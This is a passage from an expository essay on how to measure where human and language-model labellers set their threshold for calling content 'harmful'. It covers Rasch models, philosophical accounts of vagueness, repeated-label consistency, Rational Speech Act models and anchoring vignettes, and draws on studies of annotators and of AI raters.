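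The political remark and the swearing had the same share on the forum, so if only the standard had changed, they would also have the same share on the children's site. This holds for any noise curve the two items share, even if all verdicts on the children's site are noisier. Their shares there differ, so a shift in the standard alone can't explain the verdicts unless the two items have different spreads. If labellers varied ten times as much on the political remark as on the swearing, lowering the standard by one unit would raise the remark's share only from 50% to 54%.

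The choice of curve matters more for items with very high or low shares. On the logistic curve, the first two items shift by nearly equal amounts, 1.6 and 1.7 logits. An item that goes from 2% to 16% also shifts by one spread under normal noise, but it moves by about 2.1 logits on the logistic curve. It could therefore fail a test based on the Rasch model even if its harm hasn't changed.

The test also needs many labels. For an item with a share near 50%, the standard error of the shift is about 0.8 spreads with five people in each setting and about 0.18 spreads with 100 people in each.

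If the forum's moderators and the children's site's moderators each judge for their own site, a uniform shift could come from the sites' rules or from the moderators' own standards, even when the items are the same. The developer can avoid this ambiguity by asking the same people to judge for both sites, or by assigning people to sites at random.

Even with the same people and the same items, passing the test doesn't prove that the standard moved, because a uniform rise in harm would produce the same shift. The comparison between Ana and Ben worked because the comment's harm was the same for both of them, which may not hold when the audience changes.

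A defender of the stricter standard can reply that mockery, swearing and instructions for a dangerous stunt affect children in different ways, so it would be a strange coincidence if each did exactly one extra unit of harm. This argument is reasonable and gets stronger as the items become more varied. However, it relies on a belief about how children are hurt that doesn't come from the verdicts. It is also weak when all the items are similar, since children may well suffer about the same extra harm from twenty different insults.

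A failed test is also ambiguous because it doesn't show which items changed. The political remark may do less harm on the children's site, because children don't understand the reference, or the other two items may do more harm there.

Sometimes a developer knows that the harm can't have changed. Sachdeva and Boudol had language models answer the ten hate speech questions in the original order, from sentiment to genocide, and then in reverse. The comments were identical, so only the models' standards could have changed, and for most of the models those standards rose. The odds of a more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5 and 1.84 (0.6 logits, or about 0.4 spreads) for GPT-OSS 120B. The effect was statistically clear in four of the nine models.

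### Language models as raters

Sachdeva and Boudol present their study as a demonstration of how to apply Rasch measurement to language models that rate texts. In one part, they placed nine models on the human hate speech scale. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human labels, then estimated each model's standard using the 70 comments in the reference set, each of which had more than 200 human annotations.

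All nine models had lower standards than the median human rater, so they more readily rated comments as hateful. GPT-5.4 was closest to the human median, at −0.18 logits, and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest away, at −1.27. Given the same comment and question, Llama's odds of moving to a more hateful rating were about three times GPT-5.4's. In a larger set of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general index of capability tended to have higher standards (correlation 0.52). The paper suggests changes in training, the spread of reasoning models or better judgement as possible reasons, but the correlation doesn't show which of these is responsible.

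The researchers built a scale from the models' labels alone, using 5,990 comments. It put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (a rank correlation of 0.92), but it could not show that the models were collectively stricter than people, because the zero on each scale was arbitrary. Only distances, such as the gap between "insult" and "violence", were comparable across the scales. To draw both scales on one axis, the researchers lined them up at the question about sentiment. If models and people treat that question differently, every other question will appear out of place.

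The models also agreed with one another more than people did on most questions. On whether a comment was hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.86 for the models and 0.66 for people. A developer who judged labels by agreement alone might therefore prefer the models and adopt their lower standard without noticing.

If a model simply had a lower standard than people, its standard should be lower by the same amount on every question. The study's version of the equal-shift test used a separate correction for each of the 90 combinations of model and question, and 30 were statistically significant. All nine models were stricter than their general standard predicted on the overall hate speech question, and they were generally more lenient than predicted on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

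One comment about violence against disabled people shows how large the differences can be. About 88% of both humans and models said it called for violence, but 75% of humans and only 11% of models said it called for genocide. The shift is zero on the first question and 1.9 spreads on the second. This gap is not typical, because the researchers chose the comment for its large disagreement and 11% is only one model out of nine. The joint test of all 90 corrections is much stronger evidence, with a chi-squared value of 500 against about 90 expected by chance. According to the paper, models seem to read the most severe questions more literally than people do, but apply the general label "hate speech" more broadly.

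The models' thresholds also appeared to depend on whom a comment targeted. All nine had lower thresholds for comments about Muslims than their general level, while most had higher ones for comments about gay people. The paper describes these as different "hate thresholds", but it fixed each comment's degree of hatefulness at the human value, so any disagreement between models and people about how hateful a comment is had to appear in the threshold. A model that considered the comments about Muslims more hateful than people did would produce the same result as one that tolerated less hatefulness towards Muslims.

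### Is one scale enough?

The Rasch model assumes that all labellers place items on the same scale and differ only in their thresholds. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, report some of the best evidence for this assumption. Four people with lived experience of disability rated how harmful 175 prompts were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the twelve categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. Labellers who shared a scale but had different thresholds would produce this pattern.

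The result is less decisive than the correlation suggests. There were only four raters, and each category contained 10 to 32 prompts, so averaging within a category could hide disagreements about individual prompts. The paper also reports that each annotator gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability, which is hard to reconcile with almost identical rankings.

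Kim and colleagues collected two yes/no labels for each response that language models gave to these prompts. The two labels conflicted on 27.2% of the 525 responses, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged only 0.31. Labellers could disagree this much even if they shared a single scale. Suppose that two labellers' standards are two spreads apart and an item lies halfway between them. One labeller will call it harmful 84% of the time and the other 16%, so their labels will differ 73% of the time, even though both would rank every item in the same order.

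Agreement also varied between categories. It was lowest for pity, at 0.09, and for erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters), at 0.18, and highest for physical harm and stereotyping. The annotators may have had different ideas of what makes a response pitying, or more of the responses in the pity and erasure categories may have fallen between their standards.

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, provide a little more support for a common scale. Their annotators labelled difficult prompts on four levels, from completely safe to completely harmful. When two annotators labelled the same prompt differently, they usually chose neighbouring levels. If they had been judging quite different qualities, they would probably have chosen opposite ends more often.

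The hate speech data are harder to reconcile with the strictest form of a single scale. The Rasch model assumes that every question is equally closely tied to x, so all pairs of questions should be about equally correlated after allowing for the coarse answer options. Kennedy and colleagues found correlations from 0.31 to 0.93. A common factor is plausible because all the correlations are positive, but some questions must also measure something else. For example, a comment can be insulting without threatening anyone, and a single score can't show whether a labeller objected to an insult or a threat.

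"Harmful" may also leave open who suffers the harm. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, had 637 annotators rate AI-generated images from a set of 1,000, using a scale from 0 to 4. They asked "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" All the demographic groups gave higher average ratings for others than for themselves, but the gap varied:

| Group | For oneself | For others | Gap |
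|---|---|---|---|
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |

If the two questions differed only by a fixed amount of difficulty, the gaps should be about equal across groups. Groups that gave low ratings could have smaller gaps because their ratings were near the bottom of the scale, but White annotators gave the lowest ratings and still had a larger gap than Black annotators. Images of women don't explain the difference between men and women either, since it hardly changed when Wang and colleagues removed 350 sexual and gender-related images.

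Still, annotators may use their own standard for the first question and their estimate of other people's for the second, so the results need not imply two kinds of harm. The ratings fit this explanation fairly well. The ethnic groups' average ratings for others differ by at most 0.20, compared with 0.39 for their ratings for themselves. On this account, the groups largely agree about how others would react but differ in their own standards. If a form asks only "Is this harmful?", some people may answer for themselves and some for others, and the developer won't know which.

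In *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) looked directly for several dimensions in people's moral judgements. Annotators chose the less ethical of two everyday actions, such as asking a family to keep a toddler quiet in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's eggs. For 20 such pairs, they collected answers from 1,000 additional people and fitted latent trait models, which explain each person's answers by one or more hidden traits. With one trait that affects all questions equally, such a model is essentially the Rasch model. Even with several traits, the models explained little more than a model that treated all the answers as unrelated.

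This result is weak evidence that moral disagreement is too complicated for any small number of scales. Someone with strict standards condemns both actions in a pair more readily, so strictness, the trait that the Rasch model measures, cancels out of the choice between them, and the analysis could not have detected it. Lourie and colleagues also compared their models with a benchmark that assigned each observed pattern of answers a probability equal to its observed frequency. Twenty two-way questions allow more than a million patterns, so few of the 1,000 people are likely to have shared one, and even a correct model would fall far short of the benchmark. They add that they paired the actions at random, so annotators often had to compare unrelated actions, neither of which was clearly worse.

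If one scale is not enough, a developer can fit several. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did this with their 56 posts, which mentioned eight social groups, including women, immigrants and Muslims. They fitted a separate Rasch model to the seven posts about each group, giving each participant eight tendencies to say "hate" instead of one. Participants who considered a group more competent were more inclined to label posts about it as hate speech. The effect was 0.07 logits per point on an eight-point scale of competence, or about 0.3 spreads from one end of the scale to the other. The researchers chose eight tendencies in advance and did not test whether one was enough. Each tendency was estimated from only seven answers, about posts selected because earlier annotators had disagreed on them.

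Another drawback of separate scales is that each has its own arbitrary zero. The eight models can show that a participant is stricter than others about posts on immigrants and more lenient than others about posts on women. But if participants overall label posts about one group "hate" more often, the models can't show whether participants are stricter about that group or the seven posts about it are worse.

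## Standards with no sharp edge

So far, t has been a single number for each labeller and context. But "harmful" is vague, and a word without an agreed cut-off may not have such a number for a developer to find. Philosophers disagree about what such a word has instead.

### Three accounts of a vague word

The sorites paradox illustrates the disagreement. Imagine a thousand comments that run from a vicious threat to "good morning", each very slightly milder than the last. The threat is harmful, and if one comment is harmful, the next seems to be harmful too, since hardly anyone could tell them apart. But repeating that inference down the list leads to the conclusion that "good morning" is harmful.

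The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that such a word has a sharp cut-off which nobody can locate. On his view, comment 612 might be harmful and comment 613 not, so one of the steps is false. Égré and Spector group his view with others that trace vagueness to our limited ability to tell close quantities apart. Williamson's view keeps ordinary logic intact and makes t a single number. But it's hard to see what would put the cut-off at 612 when no speaker has ever drawn a line there. Labels might not reveal the cut-off either. A developer can estimate the degree at which half the labellers say "harmful", but if there is a true cut-off, the labellers could all be too lenient.

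On Égré and Spector's own account, the language leaves t open, so there is a distribution over cut-offs instead of a single hidden cut-off. Each step in the chain is then very safe. If neighbouring comments are 0.01 spreads apart and the cut-offs are normally distributed, the chance that the cut-off falls between them is at most 0.4%. The whole chain covers ten spreads, so these small chances can add up to near certainty. On this account, a developer should estimate the distribution's centre, t, and its width, s.

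A word with an open cut-off can also be useful. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, consider someone who went to a party and thinks that about 70 people came, but can't rule out 55 or 85. "Between 60 and 80" might be false, and "between 40 and 100" doesn't convey her best guess. "Around 70" means "within some distance of 70", with the distance left open. For almost any distance, 72 counts as around 70, but 85 counts only if the distance is at least 15. A hearer who doesn't know the distance will therefore think numbers near 70 more likely, without ruling out 85.

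Other philosophers say that truth comes in degrees. The claim that a borderline comment is harmful might be 0.6 true, and each step along the chain makes the claim slightly less true. A developer would want the whole curve from degree of harm to degree of truth. We need a further assumption about how people answer to read this curve off the labels, so that "harmful" is 0.31 true of a comment that 31% of labellers call harmful. If everyone said "harmful" whenever it was more than half true, 100% of labellers would call the 0.6 comment harmful, rather than 60%.

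Labellers can split evenly over an item that isn't borderline. Égré and Spector imagine a speaker who calls squares "rectangles" half the time and "rhombuses" the other half, although a square is clearly both. Similarly, labellers who must tag a comment as either an insult or a threat may split evenly over one that is clearly both.

The formula Φ((x − t)/s) can fit verdicts under all three accounts, so verdicts can't be used to tell which account is correct. Under one account, disagreement means that somebody has made a mistake. Under another, it means that people have filled in an open standard differently, and under the third, that both sides are partly right. Whichever is correct, a given group of labellers still splits evenly at some degree of harm, and a developer can treat that degree as the group's t.

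### Three sources of one curve

Even with t defined in this way, s can mean several things. Suppose the mocking comment has x = 1 and the forum has t = 1.5 and s = 1, so that 31% of verdicts are "harmful". At least three processes would produce that share:

| What varies | What happens | Share of "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Everyone has a firm standard of 1.5, but impressions of the comment vary around 1 with standard deviation 1 | 31% |
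| One person's standard | Everyone sees that the comment is at 1, but each person's standard wanders around 1.5 with standard deviation 1 | 31% |
| Standards across people | Everyone sees that the comment is at 1 and has a fixed, sharp standard, but these standards vary around 1.5 with standard deviation 1 | 31% |

The curve has the same S shape for every item, whichever process is at work. If a hundred people each label the comment once, about 31 will call it "harmful" in each of the three cases.

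Having them label it again the next day would show the difference. If each person has a fixed standard, the same 31 people would say "harmful" again. If impressions or standards vary within a person, about 31 people would still say it, but only about ten of them would be the same. A developer can predict Ana's verdicts separately from Ben's only if stable differences between people account for some of the spread. Clearer guidelines might make a person's standard more consistent, and more time to read might reduce misperception.

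### Asking the same person twice

Repeated labels can measure ρ (rho), the share of the variance s² that comes from lasting differences between labellers. The rest varies from one occasion to the next. When the same person judges an item twice, the two underlying judgements have a correlation of ρ.

The calculation is simplest for an item exactly at the standard, where each verdict depends only on whether a normal variable with mean zero comes out positive or negative. Two such variables with correlation ρ can be pictured as the shadows of one randomly pointing arrow on two lines, which meet at an angle of arccos(ρ). The shadows have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π, so the verdicts agree with probability

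1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

| Stable share of variance, ρ | Chance that one person's two verdicts agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 1 | 100% |

Two people chosen at random agree on a borderline item only 50% of the time, whatever ρ is. We can estimate ρ from the observed rate a at which people repeat their own verdicts by inverting the formula, which gives ρ = sin(π(a − 1/2)). If 200 people label a borderline comment twice and 67% of them repeat their verdict, the estimate is about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.09.

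We learn much less from items far from the standard. If 98% of people call a comment harmful, two strangers will agree on it 96% of the time, so we learn little when a labeller repeats her verdict. The mocking comment is in between. Two strangers on the forum agree about it 57% of the time, and one person with ρ = 0.5 agrees with herself 71% of the time.

The formula is valid only if the second verdict is a fresh judgement. Suppose ρ is zero but 30% of labellers remember their first answer and repeat it. Agreement rises to 65%, and the developer estimates ρ at 0.45. Waiting longer between the two labels reduces this error, but it also gives people time to change their minds, which lowers the estimate.

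People's lasting opinions about particular items also matter. Ana may be lenient in general but firmly against jokes about stammering. That opinion raises ρ when she sees the same joke twice, but it doesn't help predict how she will judge a remark about politics. Suppose her general standard accounts for 0.2 of the variance and opinions about single items for 0.3. Then she repeats her verdict on one borderline item 67% of the time, but her verdicts on two different borderline items match only 56% of the time. The Rasch model's single standard for each labeller captures only the general part.

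Repeats of one item can't distinguish a wandering standard from misperception, since both vary within a person. Several items judged in one sitting can help. If Ana's standard is low on Tuesday, she will be strict about everything she sees that day, whereas misreading one comment does not affect the next. Verdicts on different items should therefore go together more within a sitting than across sittings if her standard wanders. (The mix of cases she has just seen may be what moves it.)

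### How consistent annotators are

Annotators often rate similar items inconsistently. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, where people rated chatbots' responses, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

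The 36% is hard to interpret because it comes from 100 annotators rating only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. The three pairs they considered equivalent give a cleaner measure, with 29% of ratings differing by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. A reader could take the second prompt for a clumsy engineering question, so some of these gaps may reflect a difference in perceived harm.

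Another example is harder to explain that way. One annotator gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to one about children abusing a cat over several days, with its injuries described. On the four pairs with a real difference, 8% of ratings put the two prompts in the wrong order by more than 15 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a person rated identical exchanges inconsistently. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no opinion. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 were "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. The researchers attributed four cases to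 confusion or carelessness and one to a real but unsettled opinion. Because they selected the cases for inconsistency and sorted them by judging the content, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among annotators generally.

The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea of a non-attitude. He reported in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question, months apart, were close to random. In a threshold model, a labeller with no opinion has a very large spread. On a single borderline item, she looks the same as a labeller with a clear standard, because both say "harmful" half the time. Labels on a range of items can distinguish them, because only the labeller with a clear standard changes her answers as the items get worse.

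In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency tends to go with more permissive judgements, and argue that standard noise models are poorly suited to this pattern.

A simple threshold model can produce the same pattern, however. Suppose a prompt has x = 2.5 and two labellers have equal noise, with a standard deviation of 1. The strict one has t = 0.5, calls the prompt harmful 98% of the time and agrees with herself 96% of the time. The lenient one has t = 2, calls it harmful 69% of the time and agrees with himself 57% of the time. He is less consistent because the prompt is closer to his standard, not because he is more careless. Ratings near the top of a 100-point scale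 also have less room to vary. If most prompts in a set are fairly harmful, filtering for consistency will remove lenient labellers and so lower the average standard. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't use them to screen out inconsistent labelers in advance. Consistency checks also miss people who consistently interpret the question in an unintended way.

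### Inferring degree and standard together

Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman proposed a model of how a hearer infers both the degree and the standard from a single sentence. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the model in general form. The model starts from the comparison class, the set of things a speaker judges the item against. Suppose the class is comments on the forum, and let P(x) be the share of them with degree x.

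The model has three steps. A literal listener who knew t would keep only the degrees above it:

L₀(x | "harmful", t) = P(x)/P(above t) if x > t, and 0 otherwise.

A speaker who knows both x and t chooses what to say according to how well it would inform that listener:

S("harmful" | x, t) ∝ exp(α(log L₀(x | "harmful", t) − C)),

where C is the effort of saying the word and α measures how strongly the speaker favours the more useful option. The real listener knows neither x nor t, and works backwards from the speaker's choice to both:

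L₁(x, t | "harmful") ∝ P(x) P(t) S("harmful" | x, t).

A small example shows what this does. Let comments have degrees 0, 1, 2 and 3, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The standard may be 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5, and the listener considers each equally likely. Set α = 1 and C = 0, and let the speaker's alternative be silence, which leaves the listener with P(x). The speaker then says "harmful" of a comment above t with probability 1/(1 + G), where G is the share of comments above t. For the three standards, G is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the probabilities are 0.625, 0.769 and 0.909. Multiplying each by P(x) and rescaling gives the listener's beliefs after hearing "That comment is harmful":

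| | t = 0.5 | t = 1.5 | t = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 27% | – | – |
| x = 2 | 18% | 22% | – |
| x = 3 | 9% | 11% | 13% |

Before hearing the word, the listener expected a degree of 1.0 on average. She now expects 2.1, and her best estimate of the standard is 1.1.

The word did little more than set some of the cells to zero. Within the first column, the ratio of 27% to 18% is the prior ratio of 30% to 20%. Along each row, the probabilities depend on how many comments lie above each standard, which also comes from the prior. If the forum is much nastier and the four shares are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the same sentence leads to an average degree of 2.5 and a standard of 1.3. The estimates therefore come mainly from the distribution of degrees and the assumption that every standard was equally likely at the start.

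The model also doesn't measure distance. As with noise-free verdicts, cubing every degree and standard would leave every percentage in the table the same. The listener has learned where the standard probably falls among the forum's comments, but she can't tell how much harm that is unless she already knew how much harm the comments do.

For height, the distribution can be measured with census data and a tape measure. If a developer had such a distribution for harm, she could use it to locate standards directly. For example, if a labeller without noise calls 30% of randomly chosen comments from the first forum harmful, the labeller's standard must lie between 1 and 2. But the developer can't get the distribution from verdicts, because they depend only on margins. If she instead assumed that degrees have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on every site, she would rule out the possibility that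 comments on the children's site are milder on average.

### A test of the model

*The Language of Generalization* tested a version of this model on the thirty generic sentences mentioned earlier. The degree is a prevalence, such as the share of robins that lay eggs, and a sentence is true when the prevalence exceeds a threshold. The researchers measured the prior separately by asking 57 people to estimate what percentage of various animals had each property. This gave them the kind of independent information about x that a developer lacks for harm.

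About half of robins lay eggs and about half are female, yet 94% of people accepted "Robins lay eggs" and only about half accepted "Robins are female". The model explains the difference by comparing robins with other kinds of animals, the comparison class. Many kinds lay no eggs, so hearing "Robins lay eggs" makes a person's estimate of how many robins do so more accurate. Hearing "Robins are female" adds no information, because nearly every kind of animal is half female.

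Prevalence alone explained 51% of the variance in how often people accepted the sentences. A model that used the measured priors and the same fixed threshold for every sentence explained 93%. Its best fit had a threshold of 0.34 and treated 20% of answers as random. Letting the threshold be uncertain raised the variance explained to 99.8% and cut the mean squared error from 0.011 to 0.00035, with two fewer parameters. The fixed-threshold model predicted 90% acceptance for both "Peacocks have beautiful feathers" and "Tigers eat people", but 99% of people accepted the first and 69% accepted the second.

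The result is weak evidence about whether individuals have sharp thresholds, because each participant judged each sentence only once. The 69% for tigers could come from people who each hesitate or from people who each have a sharp threshold but set it at different points.

With real animals, the researchers could only measure people's beliefs, but in a later experiment they changed participants' beliefs about how often a property occurs across categories. This changed which statements like "Herb X makes animals sleepy" participants accepted, in the direction the model predicts. If labellers behave the same way, their standard for "harmful" will depend partly on what they think people normally post on a site.

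### Objections to the model

Lassiter and Goodman's model assumes that the speaker knows the exact degree, but labellers seldom do. Égré and colleagues examine a closely related model that allows for uncertain speakers. They prove that the speaker's choice of words depends only on which values she considers possible, not on how likely she thinks each one is. Under this model, a moderator who thinks a comment is probably a joke but possibly a threat would choose the same words as one who thinks it is probably a threat but possibly a joke. This prediction seems wrong for moderators, as it does for the party guest who says "around 70".

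People may also have different comparison classes in mind. "He is tall", said of a basketball player, could mean tall for a person or tall for a player. Scontras and colleagues describe an extension in which the listener also infers the class. This makes the model more realistic but adds another unknown. Two labellers with the same habits may give different labels because one compares a comment with everything on the internet and the other with the rest of the forum.

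Standards also depend on the judge's own characteristics. Égré and colleagues cite evidence that people apply "tall" and "heavy" partly in relation to their own height and weight. If people who have been bullied also judge mockery partly by that experience, labellers' standards will differ persistently even when they agree on the comparison class.

Qing and Franke (2014) offer a rival model that starts from the speaker. It explains the use of an adjective as the result of reasoning about which use would communicate best, given the statistics of a comparison class that people can see. This is closer to annotation, since labellers apply the word rather than interpret someone else's use of it, but the model still requires a known distribution of degrees.

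*Metasemantics without semantic intentions (2022)* argues that a salient comparison class, not speakers' intentions, sets the standard. If so, a moderator who sincerely applies the wrong class can be mistaken about the standard itself, and recovering her threshold t would not reveal the forum's.

Some phrases depend much less on context. *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention* contrasts "That pole is long", which leaves the threshold open, with "That pole is longer than this knife", which sets it at the length of the knife. A developer can likewise show every labeller the same reference comment and ask whether another comment is more harmful.

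## Reference points that fix the scale

Comparing every comment with the same reference comment shows whether each is more or less harmful than the reference, but not how harmful the reference is. To place a standard on a scale of harm, a developer needs to know a comment's position on that scale from a source other than the verdicts. Ideally, she would measure the harm, x, directly.

### Measuring the degree independently

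Loudness is an easy case, because a sound meter gives x in decibels. Suppose that customers in a café hear two recordings and say whether each is too loud. At 60 decibels 16% say yes, and at 80 decibels 84% do. These shares correspond to margins of −1 and +1, so

(60 − t)/s = −1 and (80 − t)/s = +1.

Adding the equations gives t = 70, and subtracting them gives s = 10. With 100 people per recording, each estimate has a standard error of about 1.1 decibels.

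With more recordings, the developer can plot the margins against decibels. The threshold account predicts a straight line with slope 1/s that crosses zero at t, where half the listeners say "too loud". So 31% of listeners should say "too loud" at 65 decibels and 69% at 75. If they don't, the noise isn't normal or people aren't judging loudness by decibels.

The crossing point, where listeners split evenly, depends on fewer assumptions than the spread. It is the same sound whatever the noise curve or the developer's units. Estimating it from recordings far from it in loudness is riskier. Sound pressure rises tenfold between 60 and 80 decibels, so someone who plotted pressure and took the midpoint would put the standard at about 75 decibels. A few recordings near 70 decibels would show where listeners actually split.

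Suppose the crossing point is 70 decibels in the café and 50 in a hospital ward. The ward's crossing point is lower either because people accept less harm there or because patients suffer more harm per decibel. Someone would have to measure the harm, perhaps as lost sleep, to find out which.

*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide for survey researchers, gives two examples of outside measurements. Researchers can use public records to check whether people voted, and medical tests to check people's ratings of their own health. For online content, a developer might record how much money a type of scam message costs its victims, but she has no obvious equivalent for mockery.

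Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, used the crossing-point method to study when language models decide to act. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. The researchers computed x by a rule. The state of a room is a whole number v, with 0 as normal, and a tool changes it by k steps. The degree is how much closer the room gets to normal:

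x = |v| − |v + k|.

For a very dry room (v = −2), a humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2, and an industrial dehumidifier that removes three scores −3. For a dangerously wet room (v = 3), the humidifier scores −2 and the dehumidifier scores +3. The correct answer is "yes" whenever x is above zero, so this scale has a meaningful zero.

Dong and colleagues asked 44 open models 1,880 such questions and fitted a logistic curve to each model's share of "yes" answers. The curve crosses 50% at t and has slope a, which corresponds to a spread of roughly 1.6/a. In the Qwen3 family, the slope rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion, so the spread fell from about 4.7 units to 2.8. Even the smaller spread is large on a scale from −3 to +3.

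Of the 21 models with a well-determined crossing point and step-by-step reasoning switched off, 18 had a standard above zero, so they answered "yes" less often than the rule warranted. Model size didn't determine the standard, since two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, which are the same size, had standards of +2.18 and −1.10.

These numbers are less precise than they look. The models responded to whether an action helped, but hardly at all to how much. Their share of "yes" answers typically jumped between x = −1 and x = 0 and was flat on either side. In 9 of the 21 models, the observed share never reached 50%, so only the fitted curve crosses 50%. Dong and colleagues therefore interpret only the sign and rank of each standard. The degrees are also uncertain, because language models annotated what each tool does. When a model from another family repeated the annotation, it chose exactly the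 same strength for only two-thirds of the tools, although errors at that rate did not change the ranking of the standards.

Some models are biased toward the word "No". To detect this, the researchers also asked reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" means that the model would act. A bias toward "No" raises the crossing point under the original wording and lowers it by the same amount under the reversed one. A model with crossing points of +3.5 and −3.5 would have a standard of zero and a bias toward "No" of 3.5 units. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B came close to this pattern. The other twelve models tested still had a standard for acting above zero after the correction.

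The study also provides evidence that t and s are separate properties of a model. The researchers shifted a model's internal activations towards those that accompany its "yes" answers, then trained an unshifted copy to imitate the result. In Qwen3.5-9B, this lowered the crossing point from +1.88 to +0.86 but barely changed the slope (0.75 to 0.73). The slope didn't change significantly in any of the four models they trained this way. Training on the correct answers changed both, raising Qwen3.5-9B's slope to 1.22 and lowering its crossing point to +0.18.

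A standard measured on one scale may not carry over to other decisions. Across models, the crossing point had a correlation of −0.01 with the corresponding measure on When2Call, a benchmark about when to use software tools.

### Anchoring vignettes

If nobody can measure x, a developer can ask everyone to judge the same fixed descriptions, which survey researchers call anchoring vignettes. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed them in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* for surveys in which people answer the same question by different standards. They quote the economist Amartya Sen on health in India. People in Kerala live longest but report far more illness than people in any other state, while people in states with low longevity and poor medical care, such as Bihar, report the least. Americans report even more illness than Keralans.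 Presumably, people with better schools and doctors more readily count themselves as ill.

To measure political influence, King and colleagues wrote five vignettes about people who lack clean drinking water. In one, Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and seems likely to win. In another, Moses can't vote and feels that nobody in the government cares. Respondents rate how much say they have in government, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say", and then rate each character on the same scale. Moses's actual influence is the same for every respondent, so differences in how they rate him reflect differences in their standards. A respondent who gives both herself and Moses "some say" has rated her influence at the same level as his, even if she and other respondents mean different things by "some".

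Not everyone has to judge the vignettes if researchers use a statistical model to make the correction. In *Comparability of self rated health*, Salomon, Tandon and Murray (2004) had 3,012 people in six countries rate their own health, but only 406 of them rated vignettes.

For harm, a vignette should describe the victim and the consequences as well as the words. For example: "A stranger mocks an adult online, and he stays upset for an hour." Moderators from the forum and the children's site could each judge this vignette by their own site's standard, alongside the mocking comment. As before, u is the children's site's extra strictness and d is the extra harm to children, and together they account for the comment's rise of one spread. Only u affects the vignette, so its shares show how to divide the rise:

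| Vignette called harmful on the forum | On the children's site | Extra strictness u | Extra harm d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 69% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |

A single vignette may have its own quirks, so King and colleagues usually use five to seven, in random order. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* offers methods for choosing them.

The method rests on two assumptions. The first, vignette equivalence, is that everyone perceives the situation in a vignette the same way, apart from random error. This would fail if some respondents took "say in government" to mean influence through elections and others took it to mean personal connections. The second, response consistency, is that people apply the same standard to the vignettes as to the real case. King and colleagues note that this would fail if respondents felt inferior to the characters and so demanded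 more influence before crediting themselves with "a lot of say".

Moderators could violate either assumption. They may be stricter about vignettes than about real comments, because a verdict on a vignette affects nobody, whereas a verdict on a real comment may lead to its removal. Suppose that u is 0.6 and d is 0.4, but the children's moderators use a standard 0.4 spreads lower for vignettes than for real comments. The vignette's margin then rises by 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and the developer wrongly concludes that children aren't hurt more. The moderators may also picture a child even though the vignette says "an adult". In that case the vignette's margin rises by u + d, as the comment's does, and the vignette can't separate u from d.

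Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping anchor?*, tested vignette equivalence and response consistency on older people in England. If everyone perceives the vignettes alike, they should perceive the same gap between any two of them, so a systematic difference in that gap is enough to reject vignette equivalence. To test response consistency, the researchers used objective health indicators to locate people's standards independently of the vignettes. They rejected both assumptions for cognitive and physical functioning, although a weaker test didn't reject response consistency for cognition.

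Moderators might do better on response consistency, because they never have to judge themselves. But passing the gap test would not show that vignette equivalence holds for them. If the children's moderators pictured a child in every vignette, and so judged each one more harmful by the same amount, the gaps between vignettes would stay the same.

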